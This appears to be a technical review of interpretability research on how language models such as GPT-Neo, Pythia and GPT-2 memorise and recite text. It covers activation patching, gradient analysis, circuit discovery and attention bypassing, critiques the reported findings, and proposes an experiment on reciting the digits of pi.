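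A model can also return to the memorised text after a mistake. In one printed example, the prompt for a newsletter from *The Nation* ends with "Take Action Now and get", and the memorised continuation begins "three actions in your inbox". When one token of the prompt was changed, the model wrote "03 in your inbox" and then reproduced the rest of the continuation word for word. Exact match is 0 because the first token is wrong. The memorisation score, which counts every matching token, would be about 0.96, assuming "three actions" is two tokens and the replacement is equally long. The unchanged opening of the prompt also contains the words "get three actions in your inbox every week", so the model could have copied some of the text that followed its mistake.

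Other continuations did not return to the memorised text. After a change to the prompt about the Washington newsletter, the model wrote a different but plausible description of the newsletter. After a change to the baseball notice, it produced partly garbled text that ended by mentioning Yamaha. Stoehr and colleagues describe most of the changed continuations as grammatical and meaningful.

### Patching at the changed token

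To trace the damage inside the model, Stoehr and colleagues took 50 memorised paragraphs and found, in each, the prompt token whose replacement did the most damage to the continuation and the first token of the continuation that changed as a result. They then patched activations at the position of the replaced token, copying them from the clean run into the damaged run and vice versa, and measured the loss at the first changed token.

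Each attention head's query, key and value vectors were patched separately. The query at one position and the key at another determine how strongly the head attends from the first position to the second, and the value is the information it copies. This is a finer test than restoring the whole residual stream vector, but it leaves out the MLP blocks, so it cannot show whether they carried the effect.

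Restoring one vector in the damaged run changed the loss by up to about 0.6, while inserting a damaged vector into the clean run changed it by at most about 0.08. This asymmetry may reflect the OR arrangement described earlier, in which one intact component can compensate for another, but the choice of metric could also produce it. If a token has a probability of 95 per cent, lowering its logit by 1 while the others stay the same adds 0.08 to the loss. If it has a probability of 5 per cent, raising its logit by 1 reduces the loss by 0.92.

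A maximum change of 0.6 is also hard to interpret without knowing how much the replacement raised the loss. If it raised the loss by 0.8, restoring one vector would undo most of the increase, but if it raised the loss by 6, the same restoration would undo only a tenth. Dividing the change by the total effect, as in the definition of recovery, would give the fraction undone.

### Gradients by layer

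Stoehr and colleagues next calculated the gradient of the loss on the 50 continuation tokens with respect to each model weight. They divided each layer into 50 components, namely four matrices for each of the 12 attention heads and two for the MLP block. They scored each component by its largest absolute gradient and averaged the scores over 50 paragraphs.

Their descriptions of the result conflict. In the abstract, they write that memorised paragraphs have larger gradients in the lower layers than non-memorised ones, but in a figure caption they write that memorised paragraphs have lower absolute gradients in those layers. The layer totals in their appendix resolve the conflict. They number the layers from 0 to 11, so layers 0 to 5 are the lower half of the model.

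| Exact match | Gradient total, all layers | Share in layers 0 to 5 | Layer with the largest total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 10 (non-memorised) | 53.01 | 29% | 6 |
| 11 to 29 | 27.14 | 40% | 6 |
| 30 to 49 | 14.30 | 54% | 1 |
| 50 (memorised) | 9.71 | 59% | 1 |

The caption is right about absolute size, since memorised paragraphs have smaller gradients in every layer. The abstract is correct only if it refers to each layer's share of the total. In layer 1, for instance, the gradients sum to 1.51 for memorised paragraphs and 3.84 for non-memorised ones, but these are 16 and 7 per cent of their totals across all layers. The main text supports this reading, because Stoehr and colleagues first note that non-memorised paragraphs have larger gradients overall, then call the different distribution across layers more surprising.

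The smaller gradients are expected, because the loss is already low when a model gives the right token a high probability. The shift towards the lower layers is more interesting, but it could also depend on confidence. It appears gradually in the two groups of partly memorised paragraphs, where the model's predictions presumably also become more confident as exact match rises. Testing predictable paragraphs that the model had not memorised would help to separate the effect of memorisation from that of confidence.

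### The head that attends to rare tokens

To find weights that matter specifically for memorised text, Stoehr and colleagues also calculated gradients for a contrastive objective:

$$\mathrm{CO}(\theta) = -L\left(x^{\mathrm{M}}; \theta\right) + D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left(x^{\mathrm{NM}}; \theta, \theta_0\right)$$

Here *θ* stands for the current weights and *θ*₀ for the original ones. Lowering the first term makes the memorised paragraph *x*ᴹ less likely. The second term penalises any change in the model's predictions on a batch of non-memorised paragraphs *x*ᴺᴹ. Both this objective and the simpler gradients pointed to the value matrix of head 2 in layer 1. Heads are also numbered from 0, so this is the third head in the second layer.

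In the Washington newsletter, this head attended particularly to words such as "Subscribe", "Washington", "email" and "offers". Heads 3 to 11 in the same layer attended more to punctuation and common words. To test whether this pattern was general, Stoehr and colleagues ranked the 50 tokens of each prompt from the rarest to the most common in their corpus. They then added up each head's attention from the first generated token to each rank over 1,000 paragraphs. For head 2, the correlation between a token's frequency and the attention it received was −0.97.

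One suggestion is that the model may identify a paragraph by its combination of rare words and use that combination to retrieve the rest. This would explain why one distinctive word can matter so much even when it is far from the continuation, and why replacing a comma or an article might have little effect.

The correlation is weaker evidence for this than it looks. Adding up attention over 1,000 paragraphs removes most of the variation between them, so the head may follow the pattern much less closely in any single paragraph. Stoehr and colleagues also do not restrict this test to memorised paragraphs, which make up only about 3 per cent of the full set, so the head may attend to rare words in all text. They report no experiment that disables only this head to see whether recitation fails.

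Memorisation may be spread across many attention heads, at least in larger models. Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro disabled heads that a model could lose without doing worse on a language benchmark. Two benchmarks gave different sets of heads, but disabling either set made GPT-2 XL, Pythia 2.8B and Pythia 6.9B reproduce much less memorised text. They conclude that memorisation does not depend on one narrow group of heads. However, they disabled between 24 and 61 per cent of all heads, which is too many to rule out a special role for a few.

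The patching experiment in GPT-Neo 125M does not confirm the role of head 2 either. Stoehr and colleagues acknowledge that patching pointed to different components than the gradients did. Activation gradients at the replaced token were also largest for the keys and queries of layer 2, rather than the values of layer 1. Their statement elsewhere that the methods point to similar components applies mainly to the weight gradients, the activation gradients in the newsletter example and the attention patterns. The methods also measure different things, since a weight gradient combines effects from every position in the passage, while patching tests activations at one changed token.

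### Retraining the selected weights

Adjusting the weights with large gradients should affect memorised text. Stoehr and colleagues tested this by training the model for ten steps on the contrastive objective, changing either all the weights, only the 0.1 per cent with the largest gradients, or a random 0.1 per cent. They also tried a second objective, which trains the model to replace each memorised continuation with the one it had produced from a damaged prompt. The table shows the average exact match after training. For non-memorised paragraphs, exact match is again measured against the model's original continuation, so every group started at 50.

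| Weights changed | Memorised, after unlearning | Non-memorised, after unlearning | Memorised, after rewriting | Non-memorised, after rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 26.90 | 45.11 | 25.65 | 37.57 |
| 0.1% with the largest gradients | 26.75 | 45.84 | 33.65 | 38.67 |
| Random 0.1% | 49.80 | 44.86 | 49.80 | 44.86 |

For unlearning, changing the selected weights worked as well as changing all of them and did slightly less damage to other text. Changing random weights barely affected the memorised paragraphs. For rewriting, Stoehr and colleagues describe the selected weights and the full set as equally effective, but the exact match on memorised paragraphs was 33.65 in one case and 25.65 in the other. The random control has the same averages for both objectives, which is odd because the two objectives would normally change the weights differently.

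The comparison with random weights is also a weaker test than it seems. The training method, Adam, adjusts the step size for each weight separately, so weights with small gradients can move about as far as weights with large ones. When weights move equally far, those with the largest gradients have the greatest immediate effect on the objective by definition. The experiment therefore shows that changing a small number of weights is enough to disrupt recitation, but not that those weights hold the text. Later studies have tested this distinction directly.

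### Finding the place in a string of digits

Pi contains no words like "Washington" or "Subscribe", so the model has to identify its position from a combination of digits. A simple calculation gives a rough estimate of how many digits it needs.

Suppose a model has memorised *N* digits that look random, and it can see the last *k* of them. The expected number of other places in the sequence with the same *k* digits is about

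$$\frac{N}{10^k}$$

In 1,000 memorised digits, a string of *k* digits would have on average one other match when *k* is 3, and 0.001 when *k* is 6. A single three-digit token would be unique only about 37 per cent of the time, and two such tokens together about 99.9 per cent of the time. Two tokens may be enough for the model to continue pi, in which case corrupting earlier digits might have little effect. In the prompt "3.1415926535", changing "159" leaves the five digits 26535 intact just before the continuation, and those digits would have on average only 0.01 other matches.

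The last six digits can be enough to find the place within pi, but this assumes that the model has already identified the sequence as pi. Its training data contains far more than 1,000 digits from other numbers, and any six-digit sequence would appear about 1,000 times in a billion random digits. The opening "3.14" or the word "pi" could therefore still be useful for identifying the sequence.

The nearest experimental evidence comes from *Understanding Memorisation in LLMs* (2024), in which Speicher, Khan and colleagues trained models to memorise random strings of letters. In Pythia 1B, they kept a short stretch of letters before each target and replaced everything earlier with other random letters. For a 1,024-letter string from a 26-letter alphabet, a stretch shorter than 5 to 10 per cent of the string was enough for nearly perfect recall late in training. Short stretches worked less well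 when the alphabet had only seven letters. The formula predicts this if 10 is replaced by the size of the alphabet, because three letters would then match about three other places in the string, compared with about 0.06 for the 26-letter alphabet.

These results support the idea that nearby tokens can identify the place, but not that the model needs as few as the calculation suggests. Five to 10 per cent of the string is about 50 to 100 letters, whereas three or four should make almost every context unique. Earlier text also mattered, although its exact letters mattered less. Random letters from the same alphabet worked well in its place, but recall suffered when Speicher and colleagues used one repeated letter instead, and dropped drastically when they removed the earlier text altogether. For pi, replacing early digits with other digits might similarly do less harm than replacing them with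 words or deleting them.

In the same tests, Speicher and colleagues found that GPT-2 models relied much more on each token's position number, so changes to earlier text mattered little as long as they did not move the later tokens. A string that a model sees in isolation during training always starts at the same position, so position is an easy cue to learn. Pi appears at many positions on web pages, so GPT-2 XL probably cannot rely on position numbers as much. Any remaining reliance on them is another reason to replace "159" with exactly one token.

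*Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models* (2026) provides separate evidence that attention heads can respond to matches of several tokens in a row. It tests Mistral 7B, which has 32 layers, on texts that repeat a sequence from earlier in the prompt. Tokens that followed a two-token match received more than twice as much attention as tokens that followed a one-token match, and a three-token match increased attention further. The matched text in these tests was in the prompt, whereas a model reciting pi has to match the digits against something in its weights.

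If the model uses nearby digits to find its place in pi, a wrong token in the output should do more harm than a wrong token early in the prompt. After the model writes one incorrect three-digit token, the error is among the last six digits for each of the next two predictions. In the newsletter from *The Nation*, the rest of the sentence could help the model return to the memorised text, but pi has no grammar or meaning to help. The model would have to disregard its mistake and find its place from digits further back. An experimenter could test this by changing one token near the start of a 30-digit prompt from pi, then repeating the run with the prompt intact and one wrong token inserted into the output.

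## How far the opening controls the rest of a passage

Stoehr and colleagues changed a token in the prompt and let GPT-Neo 125M generate freely, so the later output reflected both the change and the model's own mistakes. In *Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*, Huang, Yang and Potts (2024) removed the effect of those mistakes by keeping the correct text in place. They replaced internal states in the opening and checked whether each memorised token still followed. They also trained some of the models themselves, so they knew which passages those models had seen.

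### Models trained with and without a passage

Huang and colleagues used the Pythia family, whose developers published intermediate checkpoints and the training data in its original order. They trained two copies of one checkpoint further on the same part of the Pile. The control model received the data unchanged. For the treatment model, they replaced a few examples with new sequences, each repeated at a regular interval, usually once every 10,000 or 50,000 examples. The two copies were otherwise the same, so the control shows roughly what the treatment model would be like if it had never seen those sequences.

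A match with the training data does not prove memorisation. Stanford AI Lab's *What is verbatim memorization?* gives an example from Pythia 6.9B. Given part of a list of enzyme abbreviations, the model continues it exactly as in a text that occurs only once in its training data. A checkpoint from before the model was trained on that text produced the same continuation.

The new sequences were 100 passages of 256 tokens from news, Wikipedia, scientific papers, novels and computer code, all published after the Pile's data ends. Huang and colleagues also made a copy of each passage with its tokens in random order. Shuffling keeps the vocabulary but removes nearly all grammar and meaning, so these copies are the most similar to the digits of pi. They are still easier in one respect, because one or two words are usually enough to identify a place in a shuffled article, while pi requires several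 digits.

The models generally reproduced longer stretches of the original sequences than of the shuffled ones, except at one checkpoint of Pythia 2.8B. After a single exposure in a batch of 128 examples, Pythia 6.9B reproduced at most 12 tokens of an original sequence on average, and about 5 of a shuffled one. Huang and colleagues infer that models do more than use rare combinations of tokens as keys. If that were all they did, shuffled text should be easier to memorise, because it has plenty of those combinations.

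A master's thesis by Álvarez Lucendo, however, reports conditions in which models memorise random sequences faster than natural language. It proposes that speed depends on how much of the context a model has to combine to identify the right continuation. Speicher and colleagues likewise found that models memorised random strings faster when the strings drew on a larger alphabet, but they did not compare these with natural text. If the thesis is right, digits should take longer to memorise than shuffled words, because there are only ten digits.

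### Replacing states in the opening

In the clean run, the model receives the opening and the first *t* − 1 memorised tokens after it. Huang and colleagues replaced the residual stream vector at one position in the opening, after one layer, with the vector from the same position and layer in a run on a random text from the Pile. They then checked whether the model still predicted the *t*-th memorised token. They repeated this for every position in the opening and every layer.

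Let $q_t(j,k)$ be the share of random replacements after which the memorised token no longer appears. The dependency score and the number of dependencies are then

$$d_t = \max_{j,k}\, q_t(j,k), \qquad N_t = \left|\{(j,k) : q_t(j,k) > 0.1\}\right|$$

A score of 1 means that replacing at least one state in the opening always removes the token, and a score of 0 means that no single replacement ever does.

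These formulas follow the paper's written description of the measure and differ from its printed formulas. The paper defines *p* as the share of replacements that leave the memorised token unchanged, and gives the score as 1 minus the largest *p*. But some states can never affect the prediction, such as those after the last layer at any position except the final one. The largest *p* would therefore always be 1 and the score always 0, whereas the paper says that the first memorised token has a score of 1 by definition. The printed count has the same problem, since it counts the states whose replacement leaves the token unchanged. Stanford AI Lab describes the test in the direction used here, where a state matters if replacing it makes the memorised output disappear.

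Huang and colleagues applied the test to 50 injected sequences, both original and shuffled, in the 12-layer Pythia 160M. They give the injection rate as one in 10 million examples, but their training data for these runs contained only about 2 million, so the figure is presumably a misprint for one in 10,000. They repeated the test on 50 memorised passages from the Pile in Pythia 6.9B and got similar results.

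In both models, the share of memorised tokens that depended on the opening fell as the passage went on. For example, the first sentence of *Harry Potter and the Philosopher's Stone* describes the Dursleys as "perfectly normal, thank you very much". The prediction of "thank" depends on the states at "Mr. and Mrs. Dursley", but the prediction of "much" depends only on "thank" and "very".

Many of the dependencies followed syntax. The object of a verb depended on the verb, and a closing bracket depended on the opening one. Where a sequence had no clear structure, its tokens depended on more of the opening, especially on relatively rare tokens. Digits have no syntax, which would suggest that the opening of pi affects later tokens for longer than the opening of a novel does.

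#### Redundant cues and local chains

The score can miss an influence that several tokens share, as in the OR arrangement described earlier. For example, "Dursley" and "Privet Drive" might each be enough to identify the book. Each token of the correct continuation adds further cues, so some of the decline may reflect growing redundancy. Replacing the states of the whole opening at once would show how much of the decline is due to this redundancy.

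Huang and colleagues suggest that models memorise only some of the tokens in a passage and fill in the rest using their general knowledge of language. This is convincing for "you very much", which any competent model would write after "thank". Another possible explanation is that a model memorises every token but predicts each one from the last few, so the opening soon stops mattering.

A model could easily recall pi in short steps, with "159" leading to "265" and so on. General knowledge of language cannot supply the next digits, so a low dependency score for pi would be a sign of local memory. The same is true of the shuffled sequences, and plotting a separate curve for them would help to distinguish local memory from general knowledge of language.

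Some evidence suggests that models can learn later tokens independently of earlier ones. When Speicher and colleagues trained models on random strings, the models learned to predict the tokens correctly in no particular order. The rank correlation between a token's position and when the model learned it was mostly between −0.1 and 0.1. *Skewed Memorization in Large Language Models* (2025) likewise concludes that recalling one token need not depend on recalling the earlier ones. But it assumes that memorisation depends mainly on local context, so it is not separate evidence for that view.

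*Is Memorization Context-Sensitive?*, from October 2026, found that putting an unrelated or loosely related document before the opening changed which passages models could recall, but that this effect also shrank as the opening got longer. It tested three instruction-tuned models with 32 layers each, including Llama 3 8B, on openings of 32, 64 and 128 tokens. Most of the affected passages were close to the threshold for recall. The documents were never part of the memorised passages, so this is only indirect evidence about how the start of a passage affects its end.

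#### Tokens or more abstract features

Most memorised tokens in the dependency test relied on states in the middle layers. At layer 4 of Pythia 160M, there was still one dependency on average. Huang and colleagues conclude that recall depends on abstract features of the opening more than on its exact tokens.

A dependency on a vector in a middle layer shows only that later layers still use something from that position, because the vector usually still contains information about the identity of its token. Changing the prompt gives better evidence of whether the model depends on the exact words or on their meaning. Pythia 6.9B still produced "perfectly normal, thank you very much" when the prompt described the family as "Mr and Mrs Weasley, residing at four Privet Drive". When "Weasley" was the only change, the model instead wrote that the couple were "expecting their first child". Replacements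 with similar meanings preserved the memorised text more often than random ones did, but not reliably. Huang and colleagues later used such variations to test methods for removing memorised text.

### Moving states between the two models

In another experiment using the control model, Huang and colleagues ran the treatment model on the opening of a memorised passage, copied one of the model's internal states, and put that state in the same place in the control. If the control then produced the memorised token, the copied state had supplied what the control was missing.

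They used the 12-layer Pythia 160M, with sequences injected once every 10,000 examples, and analysed about 2,000 tokens from 120 memorised sequences. They left out the roughly 25 per cent of these tokens that the control model already predicted without any intervention. Some of the sequences were shuffled, and the control can have predicted very few of the tokens in those. The share of tokens that can be predicted without memorisation is therefore probably above 25 per cent in ordinary text and close to zero in digits.

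Copying the vector after the last layer into the control model made it produce the next memorised token in 85 per cent of cases. The model's prediction depends only on that vector, so this result mainly confirms that states from one model work in the other.

The success rate fell to almost zero when the control had to produce four memorised tokens in a row. For the last layer, this is also expected from the architecture, because no attention follows that layer. The copied vector can therefore supply only the first token, and the control must predict the other three alone. If it gets the first token right 85 per cent of the time and each of the others 25 per cent, the chance of all four is about 0.85 × 0.25³, or 1.3 per cent.

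Copying states at a single lower layer also did not make the control continue the passage. This result is more informative than the one for higher layers, because a state copied at a lower layer could in principle influence several later tokens through attention. Huang and colleagues take it as further evidence that no single state in the opening contains the whole sequence.

#### How much the control's own weights can do

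To find out which blocks differ between the models, they compared three versions of the swap at each layer. Taking the MLP block as an example, the control always received the treatment model's attention output at that layer and its residual stream from the layer below. The versions differed in what happened at the MLP block:

- In the baseline, the control's MLP block processed its own original input, with success rate $p_{\mathrm{none}}$.
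- In the input swap, the control's MLP block processed the treatment model's input, with success rate $p_{\mathrm{in}}$.
- In the output swap, the treatment model's MLP output replaced the control's, with success rate $p_{\mathrm{out}}$.

The share of the block's effect that the control can reproduce is then

$$R = \frac{p_{\mathrm{in}} - p_{\mathrm{none}}}{p_{\mathrm{out}} - p_{\mathrm{none}}}$$

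Suppose the treatment model's MLP output raises the success rate from 20 to 60 per cent, and the control's own block, given the right input, raises it from 20 to 44 per cent. *R* is then 24/40, or 0.6. A value near 1 means that the control's block can produce the same effect without having been trained on the sequence. If *R* is near 0, the effect depends on weights that changed with the injected text.

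*R* was above 0.5 for most attention and MLP blocks. The exceptions were the MLP blocks in layers 1 and 3 and the attention blocks in layers 1 and 4 (counting layers from 0), where *R* was about 0.3. Huang and colleagues consider these blocks the most likely to hold memorised information, but note that even there the control reproduced part of the effect.

*Position* (2026), which argues for more research on how models change during training, summarises the result as showing that over half of the successful interventions rely only on general language modelling components. This overstates the result, because the control's block receives a state from a model that has memorised the sequence, and earlier layers may already have added the memorised information to that state.

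A high *R* at every layer could also occur if the memory consists of small changes in many blocks. The two models come from the same checkpoint and had almost the same training, so their corresponding blocks should behave alike on most inputs. Exchanging one block at a time might then reduce recall only slightly, even if exchanging all of them would remove the passage. The experiment is good evidence that recall uses existing mechanisms, but it does not show what fraction of the memory is general knowledge.

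Another test supports the idea that the model reuses existing attention patterns. Huang and colleagues froze the attention weights of Pythia 160M and let only the MLP weights change. With sequences repeated every 10,000 examples, the model memorised 40 tokens on average, about 80 per cent of the number it memorised when all its weights could change. With sequences repeated every 50,000 examples, neither this model nor one in which only the attention weights could change memorised any verbatim. They conclude that changes to MLP weights are strictly necessary. However, the MLP blocks contain 35 per cent of the model's weights and the attention heads 17 per cent, so part of the difference may come from capacity.

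### Starting a passage and continuing it

If later tokens depend less on the opening, a model may use different components to start a memorised passage and to continue it. In *Understanding Verbatim Memorization in LLMs Through Circuit Discovery*, Lasy, Knees and Woltran (2025) looked for both sets of components in the 12-layer GPT-Neo 125M. They took 4,047 Wikipedia passages that the model reproduced perfectly from a 50-token opening, then shortened each opening until the output differed sharply from the memorised text.

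At that point the model is one token away from the memorised path. For example, after a prompt that introduces Kim Woon-sung as a South Korean fencer, it predicts "who", but the memorised passage has a full stop. To study how a passage starts, Lasy and colleagues paired this prompt with a similar one about a South Korean sprinter, after which the model predicts a full stop. To study how it continues, they used the pairs described earlier, which give the model the same opening followed by either the memorised token or the one it predicts.

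They scored all of the model's roughly 32,500 connections with a form of attribution patching that averages the gradient over five points between the corrupted and clean inputs. This reduces the error from treating the model as linear, but the scores are still approximate. They then searched for the smallest set of connections with a faithfulness of at least 0.85. Faithfulness is calculated like recovery, but with the clean and corrupted values swapped when the experiment puts corrupted states into a clean run.

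The circuits for continuing a passage were all tiny. Two of them had 14 connections, 0.04 per cent of the total, with faithfulness of 0.98 and 1.00. Among the circuits for starting a passage, one with 141 connections (0.43 per cent) reached a faithfulness of 0.95 and another with 332 (1.02 per cent) reached 0.89. The other four, including both that restored clean states in a corrupted run, needed between 5.92 and 17.28 per cent of the connections. Lasy and colleagues regard circuits above 5 per cent as noisy and tested only the smaller ones further.

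What they call the decision to retrieve a passage may simply be a circuit that favours a particular token, in this case the full stop that leads back to the memorised passage. The sentence about the sprinter comes from a text that the model has not memorised, and it ends with a full stop. Copying states from it into the run on the fencer can therefore make a full stop more likely without retrieving anything about the fencer.

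#### Transfer between the two tasks

The circuits for starting a passage also worked for continuing one. Corrupting the 141 connections in the starting circuit suppressed the memorised token about as well as corrupting every connection did. Circuits for continuing a passage worked less well for starting one. With 14, 78 and 141 connections, their faithfulness on the starting task was 0.41, 0.59 and 0.73 when corrupted states were patched into the clean run. Lasy and colleagues conclude that circuits which start memorisation can also maintain it, but circuits which only maintain it cannot start it. The rise in faithfulness with circuit size suggests that part of this asymmetry comes from comparing small circuits with larger ones.

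Even 0.41 overstates the effect of patching the smallest circuit. The patch raised the memorised token's logit relative to that of the model's preferred token, but only because it lowered the preferred token's logit more. The memorised token's logit fell from 11.66 to 8.68, and the preferred token's fell from 13.02 to 7.70.

The choice of metric also matters when restoring a continuation. When Lasy and colleagues used the 141 starting connections to do this, they reported faithfulness of 0.99, based on how rarely the model still chose the token from the wrong branch. But the memorised token came first in only 68.87 per cent of cases, compared with 97.35 per cent in the clean run and 13.26 per cent in the corrupted one. By this measure, recovery was 0.66.

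#### Transfer between kinds of text

The researchers found their circuits using Wikipedia text, then tested them on the continuation task with other parts of the Pile. The table shows the percentage of cases in which the memorised token was the model's top prediction, using the 141 starting connections.

| Text | Clean run | Corrupted run | Clean run, circuit corrupted | Corrupted run, circuit restored |
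|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 97.35 | 13.26 | 12.93 | 68.87 |
| GitHub | 77.57 | 9.87 | 9.25 | 50.04 |
| Enron emails | 86.41 | 19.55 | 3.28 | 51.53 |
| Common Crawl | 90.54 | 5.24 | 5.24 | 47.38 |

Corrupting the circuit stopped recitation in every kind of text. Restoring it recovered roughly half of the lost accuracy outside Wikipedia. The 14-connection circuit recovered much less, only 23.81 per cent on Common Crawl. Lasy and colleagues conclude that mechanisms for preventing memorised output are general, while those for inducing it depend more on the text.

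Corrupting a circuit can also prevent memorised output by disrupting the model's predictions in general. On Common Crawl, with the 14 connections corrupted, the model predicted the memorised token in 4.46 per cent of cases and the token from the alternative branch in only 17.98 per cent. Corrupting every connection raised the latter figure to 82.32 per cent. With only the 14 corrupted, the model predicted neither token in more than three quarters of cases, which looks more like damage than a switch from reciting to writing freely.

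The circuits also depended heavily on the matched prompts. When Lasy and colleagues replaced activations with zeros or averages, the continuation circuit produced the relevant token in no more than 0.15 per cent of cases. This limits how far the results apply beyond these prompt pairs, but it does not refute the circuits, because such replacements can put a model into states it does not normally reach.

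Their continuation task also covers only the first prediction after the paths divide, so it cannot show whether a model still uses the opening after another 20 or 50 tokens. Huang and colleagues' dependency test addresses that question.

### Direct and relayed effects in pi

An opening can affect a later token directly, if the model still uses information from the opening when it predicts that token, or indirectly, by determining the tokens in between. For example, if a model writes "8979" only because the prompt begins with pi, and then needs only "8979" to write the next digits, the opening affects those digits only indirectly.

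The following is a proposed design for separating the two in the 48-layer GPT-2 XL, not a completed experiment. The prompt is "3.1415926535", and the experimenter corrupts it by swapping its digits for others that give the same number of tokens. Using many different swaps avoids relying on one unusual replacement. There are three conditions:

- The opening is intact, and the experimenter supplies the true digits up to step *t* − 1. Let $A_t$ be the share of correct predictions at step *t*.
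- The opening is corrupted, but the experimenter still supplies the true digits. The share of correct predictions is $S_t$.
- The opening is corrupted, and the model generates freely from it. The share of correct predictions is $F_t$.

A fourth condition, free generation from the intact opening, gives the same result as the first for as long as the model recites pi correctly. The total effect of corrupting the opening then divides into two parts:

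$$\underbrace{A_t - F_t}_{\text{total}} = \underbrace{(A_t - S_t)}_{\text{direct}} + \underbrace{(S_t - F_t)}_{\text{relayed}}$$

Suppose that at the fifth step the model is right every time with the intact opening, 95 per cent of the time with a corrupted opening followed by the true digits, and 10 per cent of the time when it generates freely from the corrupted opening. The total effect of the opening is 90 points, but its direct effect is only 5. An experimenter who looked only at free generation would conclude that the opening still controlled the fifth token, although it had little direct effect by then.

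If GPT-2 XL determines its position in pi from about six nearby digits, the opening's direct effect should almost disappear once the supplied continuation is that long. If the effect persisted, that would suggest the model also uses the opening to identify the sequence as pi. Replacing the opening with other digits, and separately with words, would show whether the model depends on those particular digits or whether any digits would work.

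Replacing the opening of pi with that of *e* would be a sharper test than a random swap, because the corrupted prompt would then have an established continuation of its own. This requires that GPT-2 XL can recite *e* too and that the two openings have the same number of tokens. The prompt could be "2.7182818284", the opening of *e*, followed by the next ten digits of pi, 8979323846. If nearby digits determine the prediction, the model should continue with 2643, as pi does. If the opening still has a strong direct effect, the model may instead produce 0287, the digits of *e* at that point.

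In all these runs, the experimenter should compare digits rather than tokens. The model can split the same digits into different tokens, and a token comparison would count that difference as an error.

Even when the experimenter supplies the digits, the opening can act through two routes inside the model. The final position can attend to the opening directly, or it can attend to supplied digits whose vectors already contain information from the opening. To separate these routes, the experimenter could corrupt the opening while holding the vectors at all supplied digits except the last at their clean values in every layer. Any remaining loss would come from the final position's attention to the opening. Huang and colleagues' test combines the two routes, since replacing a state in the opening also changes the vectors at later tokens.

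## Why studies point to different layers

Evidence from GPT-Neo 125M and Pythia 160M, which have 12 layers each, points mostly to the lower layers. Stoehr and colleagues singled out an attention head in the second layer of GPT-Neo, and Huang and colleagues' model swaps pointed to blocks in the second to fifth layers of Pythia. In *Analyzing Memorization in Large Language Models through the Lens of Model Attribution*, Menta, Agrawal and Agarwal (2025) reached nearly the opposite conclusion, that deep attention blocks are mainly responsible for memorisation. They suppressed memorised text by switching off attention in the highest layers of larger models. The studies differ in their models, texts and methods, and each difference could account for some of the disagreement.

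### Switching off attention one layer at a time

Menta and colleagues tested GPT-Neo 1.3B (24 layers) and 2.7B (32 layers), and four Pythia models from 1.4B (24 layers) to 12B (36 layers). For each family they collected 15,000 passages from the Pile. More than 90 per cent of these could be reproduced by every model in the family. The GPT-Neo models received the first 150 tokens of a passage and had to produce the next 50, while the Pythia models received the first 32 and had to produce the next 32.

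Setting the output of an attention block to zero can make a model produce gibberish, because later layers then receive vectors unlike any in training. Menta and colleagues instead made every head in a layer attend only to the current position. The heads still transform that position's vector and add the result to the residual stream, but they bring in nothing from earlier tokens.

In GPT-Neo 1.3B, bypassing attention in a single layer near the top greatly reduced the share of passages that the model reproduced exactly, but hardly affected its benchmark scores. Doing the same in a layer near the bottom stopped recitation almost completely, but also reduced the benchmark scores to chance. The other models showed the same pattern, although bypassing one layer had less effect on recitation in the larger ones. Scores fell less on the question-answering benchmarks PIQA and ARC-Easy than on the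 language-understanding tests HellaSwag and LAMBADA.

Menta and colleagues also bypassed attention in a quarter of the layers at once. The share of exactly reproduced passages fell to nearly zero whichever quarter they chose, so recitation needs attention throughout the model. Benchmark scores fell least when they chose the top quarter. The top layers stand out because bypassing attention there does the least harm to other abilities, which is useful for preventing recitation but is weak evidence that the memory is in those layers.

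Their mathematical analysis also explains the pattern without reference to memorisation. Let *v* be the final position's vector after a layer, *α* the attention that this position gives itself, and *M* the largest distance between its vector and that of any earlier token. If *W* is a linear approximation of the MLP block and *ε* the error of that approximation, then

$$\|v_{\mathrm{bypass}} - v\| \le (1 + \|W\|)\,M\,(1 - \alpha) + \|\epsilon_{\mathrm{bypass}} - \epsilon\|$$

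The layer above can multiply this difference by up to (1 + ‖*W*‖)(1 + *α*), where *W* and *α* are that layer's own values, so a change made lower down can grow through more layers. The actual growth may be much smaller than this limit. The argument applies equally to memorised and ordinary text, so it implies that early damage will be worse for both.

The scoring makes recitation look especially fragile because one wrong token counts as a failure. The same disturbance might rarely change a model's choice between the two answers to a PIQA question. Perplexity on Wikipedia text is a fairer comparison because it reflects the probability of every word. It also rose little when Menta and colleagues bypassed the later layers of the GPT-Neo models, but they plot it on a logarithmic scale, which would make a modest rise hard to see.

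### Guessed and recalled passages

The layers involved may depend on the kind of text. In *Guess or Recall?*, Dentan, Buscaldi and Vanier (2025) distinguish between passages that a model can largely guess from their openings and passages that it has to recall. They studied 64-token samples from the Pile that Pythia models complete exactly when given the first 32 tokens. They used Pythia 2.8B and 6.9B, which have 32 layers each, and Pythia 12B, which has 36.

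One study treated attention weights as images. For each layer, a 64 × 64 grid showed how strongly each token attended to itself and to each earlier token. Each value was usually the highest across the layer's heads. The researchers then trained convolutional neural networks, a common type of image classifier, to sort the samples into proposed categories. If a category has a characteristic attention pattern, the classifier should be able to recognise it.

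An existing scheme sorts text into four categories: non-memorised text, frequent memorised passages, memorised passages built from a repeating or regularly changing pattern, and all other memorised text. The classifiers' lowest F1 score for any category, which combines false positives and missed cases, was 64.7 per cent. Dentan and colleagues compared 54 schemes, and the best had three categories: non-memorised, guessed and recalled. Its lowest F1 score was 89.0 per cent. Three categories are easier to tell apart than four, but after an adjustment for chance, this scheme still scored 83.6 per cent, compared with 63.7 per cent for the best four-category scheme.

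A memorised passage counts as guessed if roughly half or more of its continuation follows from its opening, for instance because it repeats a phrase. All others count as recalled, as the digits of pi would.

Dentan and colleagues traced the classifiers' decisions back to the attention weights to find which layers mattered. In Pythia 12B, the evidence for guessed passages peaked at layer 6 of 36. The attention grids there contained diagonal lines, which appear when the tokens of a repeated phrase attend to its earlier copy. The evidence for recalled passages was strong from layer 31 upwards, where tokens attended to the few tokens just before them, and peaked at the last layer. Non-memorised text stood out mainly in the middle layers.

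Dentan and colleagues use this result to reconcile the earlier studies. They found that 54 per cent of Stoehr and colleagues' samples were code. Strict syntax makes much of a code continuation predictable, so they think the low-layer finding reflects guessing. On this account, Menta and colleagues' bypass worked because recalling a passage depends on top layers that matter less for ordinary text.

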